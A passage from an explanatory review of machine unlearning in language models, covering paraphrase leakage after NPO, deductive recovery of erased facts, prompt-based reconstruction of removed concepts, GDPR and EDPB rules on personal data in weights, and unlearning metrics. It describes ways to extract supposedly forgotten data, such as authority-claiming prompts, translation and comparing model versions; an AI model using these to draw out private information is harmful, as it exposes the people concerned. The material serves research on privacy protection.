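Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on 26 kinds of factual relation and found that it affected some much more than others. Accuracy hardly changed on which city is a country's largest or who sings lead in a band, but it fell by 78% relative to the original score on who runs a company. In general, accuracy fell most on the relations they classed as rare.

Their ordering is only a rough guide to frequency. They ranked the relations by how readily an older model, trained on different data, had learned a regular internal structure for them, which tends to correlate with how often the subject and object appear together. The ranking also covers whole relations, not single facts, so it can't show whether the model forgot who runs obscure companies and remembered who runs famous ones. If frequency is the reason, a common fact would survive because many texts draw on the weights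 behind it, giving those weights high average curvature. A rare fact would depend on weights that little else uses, as a memorised passage does.

Losses among facts range from almost none to 78%. That range is wider than the gap between the averages for closed-book facts and recited text would suggest if the two were stored in distinct ways. It fits better with a difference of degree, in which rare facts and memorised passages both rely on narrowly used weights, while common facts rely on widely shared ones. This is still a hypothesis, because it rests largely on one edit to one family of language models. But the experiments so far don't establish a clean split between the weights that hold facts and the weights that hold text.

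Using this edit to stop a model from reciting novels would therefore probably also make the model forget the names of many chief executives. The edit would not help a company that wants only its own former chief executive forgotten, because developers cannot choose which rare facts the model loses.

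## Why erasing a fact takes more than blocking a sentence

Developers can't yet pick out the weights that hold a single fact, so most methods train the model not to produce particular sentences that state it. The fact can survive this training in three ways. The model may still state it in different words, a user may be able to infer it from other facts the model still states, or the weights may still hold it even though the model no longer reveals it.

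### The same fact in other words

A model's probabilities for all the possible answers to a question add up to 100%, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that gradient ascent and NPO shift much of the suppressed answer's probability to paraphrases of it. They call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical account of this effect, in which a gradient-ascent update moves probability from unlikely outputs to the most likely ones.

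A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model chooses between a few complete answers and gives each answer $v$ a score $z_v$, which it converts into a probability $\pi_v$. One gradient-ascent update of size $\eta$ against the target answer $u$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_u=-\eta\,(1-\pi_u)\qquad\qquad \Delta z_v=\eta\,\pi_v\quad (v\neq u)$$

Every other answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. When the target is a sentence the model has learned well, that alternative is often the same fact in different words. The table shows two updates with $\eta=2$ and invented starting values.

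| Answer | At the start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target sentence | 60% | 31% | 5% |
| Paraphrase of the target | 25% | 48% | 79% |
| A wrong answer | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Anything else | 5% | 6% | 5% |

After two updates, the target sentence has almost disappeared, but the model still gives the fact 84% of the time, down from 85% at the start. NPO makes the same change in smaller and smaller steps, so it slows the process but doesn't change its direction.

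Li and colleagues saw the effect in a 1-billion-parameter model that had learned about the 200 fictitious authors and was supposed to forget 20 of them. One question was which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in, and the original answer was that she typically writes them in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut that sentence's probability score from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered that she mainly writes in English.

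English is a good guess for any author, so this one answer is weak evidence. Li and colleagues also sampled many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had another language model rate how close each was in meaning to the target. The most probable answers were the closest. The answers after NPO were almost as close, and much closer than those of a model retrained without the 20 authors. Gradient ascent and NPO both made the likely paraphrases more probable early in training. Gradient ascent later destroyed them along with the rest of the model's output (one answer just repeated the word "always"), whereas NPO preserved them.

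Triantafillou and colleagues discuss this result as a case of confusion between untraining and concept removal. They ask whether NPO was designed for concept removal, and whether anyone should expect one method to do both. These are fair questions when documents outside the forget set state the same fact. In this experiment, however, the forget set contained every training example about the 20 authors, so untraining and concept removal should have the same result, and NPO did not fully achieve it.

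The remedy of Li and colleagues is to suppress the model's likeliest answers together with the target. In one version, they sample answers from the model and add them to the forget set. In the other, they replace the target token at each position $i$ with a mixture

$$t^i=(1-\lambda)\,e^i+\lambda\,q^i$$

where $e^i$ puts all its weight on the target token, $q^i$ is the model's own distribution over its few likeliest tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Training then makes every token in the mixture less likely.

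The version with sampled answers worked better, but its advantage varied. Li and colleagues combined forgetting and usefulness into a single score. On an 8-billion-parameter model with 20 authors to forget, their method scored 0.64, NPO 0.63 and the retrained model 0.65. With only two authors, their method scored 0.49 and NPO 0.44, both well below the retrained model's 0.62.

Their method also samples answers only to the questions in the forget set. A user might ask in another language, for instance. In a case study by Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, a model that had gone through NPO answered a biology question in English with meaningless symbols, but revealed the same kind of knowledge when they translated the material into Spanish. They propose that the target should be every text that expresses the same knowledge as a forget-set text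 $x$:

$$[x]_{\mathcal{T}}=\{\tilde{x}: x\sim_{\mathcal{T}}\tilde{x}\}$$

The symbol $\sim_{\mathcal{T}}$ means "equivalent for the task $\mathcal{T}$". A Spanish translation is equivalent if the task is to remove a fact, but perhaps not if it is to remove the exact wording of an English poem. Liao and colleagues train the model on written reasoning about why a question falls within this scope, followed by a refusal. They also use a form of gradient ascent to erase the content. The training on reasoning and refusals is closer to suppression, since a model has to recognise a subject to explain why it is refusing to discuss it.

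### Working the fact out from other facts

Even if a model can no longer state a fact in any wording, a user may be able to deduce it from the model's other answers. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) call removal superficial if the model loses the fact but keeps others that imply it, and deep if nothing that remains implies the fact.

Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of fact triples the model holds and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules for deriving new triples from old ones. The deductive closure $\Omega(\mathcal{K},\mathcal{R})$ is the smallest set that contains $\mathcal{K}$ and everything the rules can derive from it, including what they derive from facts they have already derived. If a method removes the set $U$, it has deeply unlearned the fact $k$ when

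$$k\notin\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U,\;\mathcal{R})$$

An invented family shows how much this requires. Suppose a model holds seven facts:

1. (Ana, child, Clara)
2. (Clara, mother, Ana)
3. (Ana, husband, Ben)
4. (Clara, father, Ben)
5. (Clara, brother, David)
6. (David, mother, Ana)
7. (Ben, job, baker)

Suppose also that three rules apply:

- **Rule A:** $(Y,\text{mother},X)\rightarrow(X,\text{child},Y)$. A mother has the person as her child.
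- **Rule B:** $(X,\text{husband},Z)\wedge(Y,\text{father},Z)\rightarrow(X,\text{child},Y)$. A husband's child is also his wife's child.
- **Rule C:** $(Y,\text{brother},Z)\wedge(Z,\text{mother},X)\rightarrow(Y,\text{mother},X)$. A brother's mother is also one's own.

The developer wants the model to forget fact 1, that Clara is Ana's child. If the method removes only that triple, a user can still derive it in three ways. The first uses fact 2 and rule A, and the second uses facts 3 and 4 and rule B. The third takes two steps, deriving fact 2 from facts 5 and 6 with rule C and then fact 1 with rule A. A user could therefore recover fact 2 even if the developer had deleted it too. The closure of the six remaining facts contains eight facts: those six, fact 1, and the new fact that David is also Ana's child.

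To block every route, the developer has to delete fact 1, fact 2, either fact 3 or fact 4, and either fact 5 or fact 6. That takes at least four deletions, and there are four ways to choose a set of four. Deleting facts 1, 2, 4 and 5 leaves Ana's marriage, David's mother and Ben's job, from which the rules derive only that David is Ana's child. But the model has also lost the names of Clara's father and brother, which nobody asked the developer to remove.

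Rule B, which Wu and colleagues use, fails for stepchildren, since Clara could be Ben's daughter from an earlier marriage. With real families, some of these deductions would only be good guesses, and a developer would have to decide how good a guess must be before also erasing the facts behind it.

### Measuring deep removal

Wu and colleagues score a method by comparing what it removed, $U^{\mathcal{A}}$, with the smallest sufficient deletions. By "smallest" they mean that putting any one fact back would make the target derivable again. Let $\mathcal{M}$ contain all such deletions, and let $U^*$ be the one that the method covers best. Then

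$$\text{Recall}=\max_{U\in\mathcal{M}}\frac{|U^{\mathcal{A}}\cap U|}{|U|}\qquad\qquad \text{Accuracy}=\frac{|(\mathcal{K}\setminus U^*)\setminus U^{\mathcal{A}}|}{|\mathcal{K}\setminus U^*|}$$

Recall is the share of facts in the necessary deletion that the method removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it kept. Suppose a method removed facts 1, 2, 4 and 7 from the model of Ana's family, when the necessary deletion was facts 1, 2, 4 and 5. Its recall would be 75%, because it removed three of those four facts. Its accuracy would be 67%, because it kept two of the three other facts and lost Ben's job. A user could still deduce fact 1 from facts 5 and 6. In general, any recall below 100% leaves at least one way to recover the fact being erased.

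Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birth years and jobs, and wrote 48 rules about families. They trained four models on the data and then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time. They used gradient ascent, NPO, task arithmetic and the method from the Harry Potter project, each at different strengths.

Gradient ascent could remove a single target fact with little other damage. Deep removal, which also prevents the target from being deduced from other facts, was much harder, partly because it can require deleting more than ten facts for one target. When unlearning was strong enough to reach 80% recall, gradient ascent on Llama2-7B did best, but it kept only 77% of the other facts. NPO kept 74% on Llama3-8B, and the Harry Potter method never kept more than 21%. These figures understate the difficulty, because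 a user can usually still deduce the target at 80% recall.

The damage was mostly to related facts. When gradient ascent reached the required recall on the two Llama models, more than 80% of the biographical facts survived, but only about 60% of the family facts did. Three of the four methods did better on the two larger models than on the two smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better, so removing one fact weakens those that imply it. Other explanations are hard to rule out, because there were only four models and they also differ in their training data.

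Users can make these deductions themselves, even though many may never appear in a model's output because language models often fail to combine facts they hold. For example, someone who learns from the model that Ana's husband is Ben and that Clara's father is Ben can work out how Ana and Clara are probably related.

Deep removal can therefore require more than retraining without every document that states fact 1, since other documents may state facts 2 to 6.

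### Concepts that a user can rebuild

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, extend the argument from facts to concepts. They divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which a model can build from them. In their example, the axioms are ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops.

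Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows what cats are and what "big" and "striped" mean, because it needs the last two to recognise zebras. A user can then describe a tiger in the prompt, perhaps under an invented name, and the model can reason about it again. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning and $\hat{X}$ the questions it should no longer answer, then

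$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt}+\hat{X})\approx M(\hat{X})$$

Even a model that had never trained on anything about tigers could reconstruct that knowledge from the axioms. Removing the axioms as well would prevent this, but the model could then no longer reason about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to prevent a use of the model must also filter prompts and answers, and they expect such filters to have limits too.

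Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and they restrict it to unlearning for content regulation rather than privacy. The restriction makes sense because a user can define a tiger in a prompt without knowing much about tigers. Clara's date of birth doesn't follow from anything general, so a user could supply it only by already knowing it. The argument therefore applies best to concepts and procedures, less to facts that follow from a few others, and hardly at all to arbitrary details.

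### How the training text affects later removal

Facts that don't imply each other can still be hard to separate if the model learned them from the same passage. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* reports experiments on the fictitious authors and on an 862-fact version of Wu and colleagues' family data. The researchers taught models the same facts in different forms, then tried to remove some of them with gradient ascent or task arithmetic.

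An earlier version of *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* compares models trained on one sentence per fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", with models trained on three paraphrases of each fact. After training on one sentence per fact, Llama2-7B gave the missing part of the family facts an average probability of 95% in the original sentence, but only 47% in a new wording. With three paraphrases, the figures were 92% and 68%.

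To compare removals, the researchers gradually strengthened each method and recorded how fast the model lost the target facts and other facts. They scored each removal 0.5 if both disappeared at the same rate and higher if the targets disappeared faster. Removal was harder when only the target facts had appeared in three wordings, and easier when only the other facts had. It was also easier when all the facts had appeared in three wordings than when all had appeared in one, so the added protection of the other facts outweighed the added resistance of the targets.

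The researchers suggest that paraphrases give a model's knowledge more structure, which makes individual facts easier to target. That is plausible, but they didn't examine the models' internal workings. Three wordings also give a model more texts about each fact, so repetition may account for part of the effect.

The researchers then varied how many facts each passage contained. One passage gave Richard Perry's birth year, birthplace, job, wife and four children. When they tried to remove one fact from such a passage and keep the rest, the score was close to 0.5 in nearly every case, so the methods removed the neighbouring facts about as fast as the target. The score was generally around 0.6 or higher when each training text had contained a single fact. Removing a whole passage was easier than removing one fact from it. Unlearning also worked better when each fact in a passage had its own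 sentence.

This is a problem for many ordinary requests. A biography on the web usually mixes a person's career with private details, and the person may want only the private details removed from a model. The problem also makes deep removal harder, because if a developer wanted to delete four facts about Ana's family and keep three, the model would probably have learned all seven from the same texts.

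The researchers recommend varied wording and separate sentences in training data, but developers can seldom predict which facts they will have to separate. As the researchers point out, one celebrity may want a model to forget details of family life that another is happy for it to keep. All of these experiments used facts that the models learned in a short extra stage of training, so the results may differ for facts from the original training text.

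### Methods aimed at the fact itself

Some methods try to act on a fact instead of the sentences that state it. One group of these methods adapts model editing. Wu and colleagues place *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (2024) in this group. They say these methods assume that certain MLP layers hold the knowledge, and use a formula instead of training to calculate the change to the weights.

The formula in ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, guarantees that a layer returns a chosen value for one key. To remove a fact, a developer could choose a value that doesn't favour any particular answer. But a prompt about Ana and a prompt about Clara produce different keys, so changing the response to "Ana's child is" need not affect the response to "Clara's mother is". The developer would have to edit every fact in the smallest sufficient deletion separately. Also, Hase and colleagues found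 that an edit can succeed in a layer other than the one where the fact seemed to be stored.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Guo and others, examines whether to change the components that look a fact up or those that turn it into an answer. In the route Geva and colleagues traced, MLP layers first enrich the representation of a subject with many of its properties, and attention heads later pick one out. Suppose a developer changes only the later components so that the model no longer completes "Ana's child is". The enriched representation of "Ana" may still contain Clara's name, and a differently worded question could draw on it. Changing the lookup should remove the name for every question about Ana, but this depends on finding the right layers, and Choe and colleagues' experiments suggest that these differ between models.

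Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, choose their target by word instead of by layer. If a model answers that Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*, only the title carries the fact, and the rest of the sentence is ordinary English. They define the knowledge association as the model's distribution over next tokens at the point where the title begins:

$$\mathcal{K}_\theta(z_{t_0})=\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid z_{t_0})$$

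The context $z_{t_0}$ consists of the question and the part of the answer before the title. Ideally, this distribution should match that of the retrained reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Xu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded parts more likely. They derive an ideal reward for each token $v$:

$$r^*(v)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid z_t)-\log\pi_\theta(v\mid z_t)$$

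For example, if the model gives the title a probability of 90% and the retrained reference would give it 1%, the reward is $-\log 90$, or about −4.5. Since no retrained reference is available, they keep only the sign. Their method, called KARU, has four steps:

1. Train the model to refuse questions about the forget set, and use a name-recognition program to find the words that carry the facts.
2. Let the model generate answers, with a reward of −1 for each of those words and +1 for words that belong to a refusal.
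3. Push the model to spread its probability more evenly over possible tokens wherever one of those words appears. Xu and colleagues had found that models are less certain about invented facts than about ones they know.
4. Practise the retain set at the same time, with more frequent practice on questions whose representations are close to those of the forget set. These had suffered most from unlearning.

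KARU was tested on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's output. RULE is an earlier reinforcement-learning method that rewards or penalises whole answers.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
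| NPO | 38.7 | 22.9 | 33.0 | 72.1 |
| RULE | 32.7 | 23.7 | 41.1 | 71.9 |
| KARU | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

Lower scores are better in the first three columns, and higher scores are better in the last. KARU clearly did best on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences, and lost about as many neighbouring facts as the other two methods. It was no better than NPO on adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out the forgotten knowledge. A variant of KARU with a different training algorithm scored only slightly lower on these prompts, at 32.5.

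Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on recognising names. It works for the title of a novel, but less well for a fact expressed in ordinary words, such as why two people fell out. The definition also ties an association to one context and one direction. A forget set would need separate questions to cover who wrote *Carrie*, and others to cover facts that would let a user deduce the answer.

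### Whether the fact is still in the weights

The model also seems to have kept some of the facts that KARU stopped it from giving. Its score on direct questions fell by 84%, but its score on adversarial prompts fell by only 54%. Xu and colleagues report that its predictions for the forgotten words were more evenly spread than with other methods. This is weak evidence of removal, because they trained the model to spread its predictions in this way.

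A researcher can test whether an unlearned model still holds a fact by training it a little further and seeing whether the fact comes back. But the extra training may teach the model the fact again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some evaluations introduce a substantial amount of new information. A researcher could then mistake a fact the model has just relearned for one it had kept, and conclude that the unlearning had failed.

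Triantafillou and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger (2024) as a study of the difference between deleting knowledge and suppressing it. One way to tell the two apart is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and ask about the others. Suppose a model has unlearned the birthplaces of 100 invented people, each born in one of 200 equally common towns. A researcher reteaches it 50 of the birthplaces and asks for the other 50. If the weights no longer held anything about those other people, the model could only guess, and would probably get none right, or perhaps one. If it got 30 right, the weights must still have held information about them, because one person's birthplace gives no information about another's.

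This test works only if the facts are independent. Facts about Ana's family would be unsuitable, because reteaching the model that Clara's mother is Ana would also reveal that Clara is Ana's child. A negative result is also less informative than a positive one. If the other 50 answers don't come back, the knowledge may be gone, or a different kind of training might have recovered it.

A developer could also examine the model's internal representations without training it further, using Geva and colleagues' technique for turning a subject's representation into a ranking of words. If "Clara" still ranked high in the representation of "Ana" after unlearning, the developer would know that the model had kept the connection. A low rank would be less conclusive, because the model may hold the fact in a form that this technique doesn't detect.

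Feng and colleagues also found that many evaluations rely on spurious correlations, and concluded that current tests can overstate or understate the success of unlearning. They recommend that evaluators introduce as little new information as possible and consider the model's intended task. Their criticism weakens some claims that forgotten knowledge is easy to recover by retraining. It applies less to the English and Spanish examples, in which the models revealed the knowledge when questioned, without further training.

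## Private data: when the target is a fact about a person

In 2021, a chatbot called Iruda became the subject of a lawsuit in South Korea after it generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. A year later, a journalist found that GPT-3 would give details about the editor-in-chief of *MIT Technology Review*, including his phone number and information about his family. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* cites both cases as reasons for unlearning. They involve two kinds of private data. Phone numbers and account numbers are strings, which are useful only if every character is right, while family relationships, birthplaces and diagnoses are attributes, which a model can express in many ways.

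An attribute has the form of a fact triple, such as (Clara, birthplace, Leeds). If Clara asks a developer to remove her birthplace, the developer has the same target as a researcher who picks that triple as a test fact. Both want the model to stop answering "Leeds" however a user words the question. A string such as a phone number can also count as a fact, but strings and attributes need different treatment.

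Filters work well on strings with a fixed format, such as social security numbers, but most private information depends on context. The words "she has started treatment" may reveal a diagnosis in one document and nothing in another. Strings are also harder to guess. A model whose training data didn't include a person's ten-digit phone number would have one chance in ten billion of guessing it, so a correct number is close to proof that the model learned it. But if one person in ten has a certain illness, a model that always named that illness would be right for about a tenth of the people missing from its training data. Someone might also work out a person's birthplace from her school and her parents' address, but not her phone number.

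Private facts usually come from few documents, whereas hundreds might name a company's chief executive, but a model can learn a fact from only a few. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that, over stretches of 20,000 training steps, models learned 8% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in only 1 to 10 pieces of text. Privacy requests also tend to name a person rather than a statement. A developer who receives the request "Remove what you have on Clara" can't tell which facts to remove, or which of several people called Clara is asking.

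### What the GDPR covers

The main European law on such requests is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter I*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can single them out directly or indirectly, for example from a name, an identification number, location data or details of their physical, mental or economic identity.

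This definition covers both strings and attributes, and it doesn't require the information to be secret. For example, the fact that a woman used to run a company is personal data about her. She could therefore ask a developer to remove it, while her old company might want the same fact removed because it is out of date.

A person is entitled to have her data removed only in some cases. Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, requires an organisation to erase a person's data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. According to ISW Legal's *Chapter 3 · Rights of the Data Subject*, these include that the organisation no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, or that the person has withdrawn consent. Exceptions cover legal obligations, the public interest and free expression. For example, a former minister might succeed in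 having her home address erased but not her record in office. A developer who made the model forget everything about her would therefore remove more than the law requires.

### Personal data inside a model

A company can delete a row from a customer database, but it is less clear whether a model's weights contain personal data at all. In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, about this. The EDPB replied with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which guides regulators but leaves them to judge each model separately.

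The EDPB states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even when the developer never meant the model to produce it. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to resist more attacks than one that only a company's employees can use.

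Suppression is a doubtful way to meet these conditions. The EDPB notes that measures aimed at a model's outputs may make personal data harder to obtain by asking questions but no harder to extract from the model itself. If a developer publishes the weights, a refusal to discuss Clara's diagnosis offers little protection against someone who can retrain or inspect the model.

Matching the retrained reference may not be enough either, because that model may make up details, such as an illness, about people who weren't in its training data. According to the EDPB, personal data also includes inaccurate information that a model has inferred statistically.

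The EDPB also warns regulators that a successful test shows resistance only to the attacks it covers. The attacks the EDPB lists include membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat its training data, so a developer can't establish that a model is anonymous just by asking it about a few people.

Removing one person's data doesn't make a model anonymous, since the conditions for anonymity cover everyone. But developers have a legal incentive to make the whole model anonymous. If a developer trains a model unlawfully on personal data and then anonymises it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later use, provided that this use involves no personal data. Otherwise, regulators can impose fines, temporary limits or the erasure of unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model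 development*. When it adopted the opinion, the EDPB was planning guidelines on anonymisation and on collecting web data for generative AI.

### Forgetting a sequence of tokens

Long before the opinion, Jang, Yoon and colleagues tried to remove private text from language models with gradient ascent. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this for a specific sequence of tokens. They called the method "knowledge unlearning", but their targets were strings, 200-token passages from a public collection of 15,000 that models recite fairly easily. The collection includes emails, but also computer code, software licences and patents, so much of the text was only a substitute for private data.

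To decide when a model has forgotten a passage $x$ of $T$ tokens, Jang and colleagues used two measures. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the ones before:

$$\text{MA}(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})=x_t\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the model's most probable next token is the true token $x_t$, and 0 otherwise. Extraction likelihood, which they introduced, measures how much of the passage the model produces by itself:

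$$\text{EL}_n(x)=\frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n}\text{OVERLAP}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\,x_{\ge t}\big)$$

The researchers give the model the passage before each position $t$, $x_{<t}$, and have it write a continuation, $f_\theta(x_{<t})$. The overlap is the share of $n$-token runs in the continuation that also occur in the rest of the passage, $x_{\ge t}$. The researchers set $n$ to 10. Later positions give the model more of the passage to work from, so averaging the overlap over all positions covers both weak and strong attacks.

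A passage counts as forgotten when its extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy are no higher than the model's averages on text it never trained on. For the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, these thresholds were 5.53% and 34.02%. Before unlearning, the model scored 70.4% and 93.4% on 32 passages. Afterwards it scored 1.6% and 31.0%, and its average accuracy on nine general benchmarks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. A version with 125 million parameters did much worse, and its score on dialogue tasks dropped from 9.4 to 2.6.

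Jang and colleagues also tried to remove 128 passages at once, which badly damaged models of every size. Removing the same passages in four batches of 32 did almost no damage.

These measures are poorly suited to private facts. A ten-token run is longer than many phone numbers, so a model could output the right number in a new sentence and still have an extraction likelihood of zero. A birthplace may be a single token in a 200-token biography, so forgetting it would lower memorisation accuracy by only half a percentage point. Neither measure includes a direct question such as "Where was she born?".

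Jang and colleagues apply the thresholds to the average for a batch, which can also hide a failure. Suppose the model scores 2% on extraction likelihood and 31% on memorisation accuracy for 31 of 32 passages, but recites the last one perfectly and scores 100% on both. The averages are then about 5.1% and 33.2%, so the batch passes even though one person's data is fully exposed.

A later paper, *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024), reports that earlier methods significantly damage a model when a developer applies them repeatedly, as removal requests would require. This casts doubt on the encouraging result with four batches. The paper's own method, POP, approximates the weight changes that retraining without the passage would produce. The paper also introduces Remnant Memorization Accuracy, which uses token probabilities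 and could reveal leaks that the older measure, memorisation accuracy, misses. If a model gives the correct birthplace a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45%, memorisation accuracy records a failure to recall it, but a user who samples several answers will probably see the right one.

No single measure has replaced the original pair, and *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) still presents those two measures as the way to decide whether a model has forgotten a sequence. They remain reasonable for a private email that a model might reproduce. For a personal attribute, a developer also needs to test the model with reworded questions and questions that require deducing the attribute, as with any other fact.

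### Whether connected facts leak more

Attributes also differ in how closely they are tied to other information. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le tested whether these connections predict what a model still reveals after unlearning. They built one network of 1,296 characters, places and other items from the Harry Potter novels and another of 1,550 people and other items from Wikipedia articles on US senators from 2000 to 2010. Two items are linked if the source text mentions them together. They used 300 prompts on each subject, plus three variants of each prompt, one that made an emotional appeal, one that gave a logical argument and one that claimed authority.

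Shah and colleagues then gave every prompt $x$ an entanglement score:

$$\text{DWIS}(x,R)=\sum_{n\in N_x}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n,R)}$$

$N_x$ contains the items named in the prompt, $\text{freq}(n)$ is the number of times the prompt names item $n$, and $R$ is a set of central items, such as the most frequently mentioned senators. The number of hops is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest central item. A prompt that names one central senator and two people who are each one link away scores $1+0.85+0.85$, or 2.7. A prompt that names only one person, who is two links away, scores about 0.72.

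They tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters before and after two kinds of unlearning. The method from the Harry Potter project trains a model to continue forget-set prompts with generic text. The other method combines gradient ascent with a penalty that keeps the model's answers on the retain set close to the original ones.

| Model | Correlation between a prompt's score and factual recall |
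|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After the Harry Potter method | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with the penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

More connected prompts therefore leaked more after the Harry Potter method and less after gradient ascent. This reversal appeared with all four models on both subjects. Shah and colleagues suggest that the Harry Potter method overrides answers without disturbing the routes by which a model recalls them, whereas gradient ascent repeatedly damages weights that connected facts share. They didn't examine the weights to check this. The correlations are weak. After gradient ascent, the score accounts for about 2–6% of the variation in recall.

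To test for a causal effect, researchers rewrote 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts on each subject. After the Harry Potter method, naming more items raised recall from 11% to 69%, and naming fewer lowered it from 74% to 12%. Gradient ascent reversed the effect, so that naming more items lowered recall from 13% to 4% and naming fewer raised it from 37% to 62%.

These effects match the signs of the correlations, but the starting figures for gradient ascent do not. Recall was 13% on the low-scoring prompts and 37% on the high-scoring ones, so the model leaked more on the more connected prompts. The rewrites also changed what the prompts said. A sentence about Ted Kennedy voting against "the bill" became one that named a 2003 Medicare act and three senators who supposedly joined him, one of whom had died the year before. The language models that graded the answers were told to estimate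 what percentage of a response was factual but had no target fact to look for, so an unlearned model could score well by repeating details from the prompt. The study is better evidence that wording affects what an unlearned model reveals than that a fact's connections affect whether it survives unlearning.

Wording matters for private data because a stranger can pretend to be entitled to it, for example by claiming to be Clara's doctor when asking about her diagnosis. After the Harry Potter method, the 13-billion-parameter model's recall on senators rose from 30.3% with the original prompts to 48.7% when the prompts claimed authority.

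Shah and colleagues tested only public information about senators, so their results don't show that information about private individuals is easier to remove than information about public figures. Their results for gradient ascent suggest the opposite. A simpler reason to expect information about private individuals to be easier to remove is that fewer documents mention them, so a forget set is less likely to miss some.

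### A diagnosis copied to other websites

The same problem can affect someone who is not famous. Suppose a local newspaper reports a woman's diagnosis and eleven other websites copy it. She knows only about the newspaper article and asks a developer to remove it from a model. If privacy always called for untraining, the developer would only have to remove that article's effect. Under the invented formula for the chief executive's name, the share of training runs that produce a model able to give the diagnosis would then fall only from 37.5% (twelve documents) to 35.5% (eleven).

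That would not keep her illness private, and a model that readily gave the diagnosis would not meet the EDPB's condition on questions. The copies also matter to her legal request, because Article 17 refers to personal data concerning a person rather than to particular documents.

The developer may be unable to find every copy. One might use only her first name and another might call her "the mayor's sister", so a search for her full name would miss both. Removing whole documents could also erase harmless information, such as the hospital's opening date. She needs concept removal, with the concept narrowed to one fact about one person.

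*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a complete forget set leaves a privacy problem. Someone who sees a result before and after a deletion can sometimes work out what the deleted record contained, even if the retraining is perfect. The deletion can also expose people whose records remain. Suppose five employees earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand euros, and their company publishes the median, 40 thousand. The highest earner has her record deleted, and the company publishes a new median, taking the lower of the two middle values. The new median is 30 thousand, a colleague's exact salary.

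Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for one specially constructed task, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting them one at a time. They don't show that anyone could do this to a language model, but a person with copies of a model from before and after the woman's request could compare the two copies' answers about her and perhaps find out what she wanted to hide.

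Other people's deletion requests can also change what a model reveals about someone. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) cites an experiment in which Carlini and others removed the records most vulnerable to membership inference and found that different records then became more vulnerable. It also describes a hypothetical user, Bob, who tries a model before its developer publishes the weights. The model doesn't repeat his personal information, so he doesn't ask to have it deleted. The developer then processes everyone else's requests and publishes a model that does repeat it, and Bob can no longer have it removed.

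## Copyrighted text: protected wording and unprotected facts

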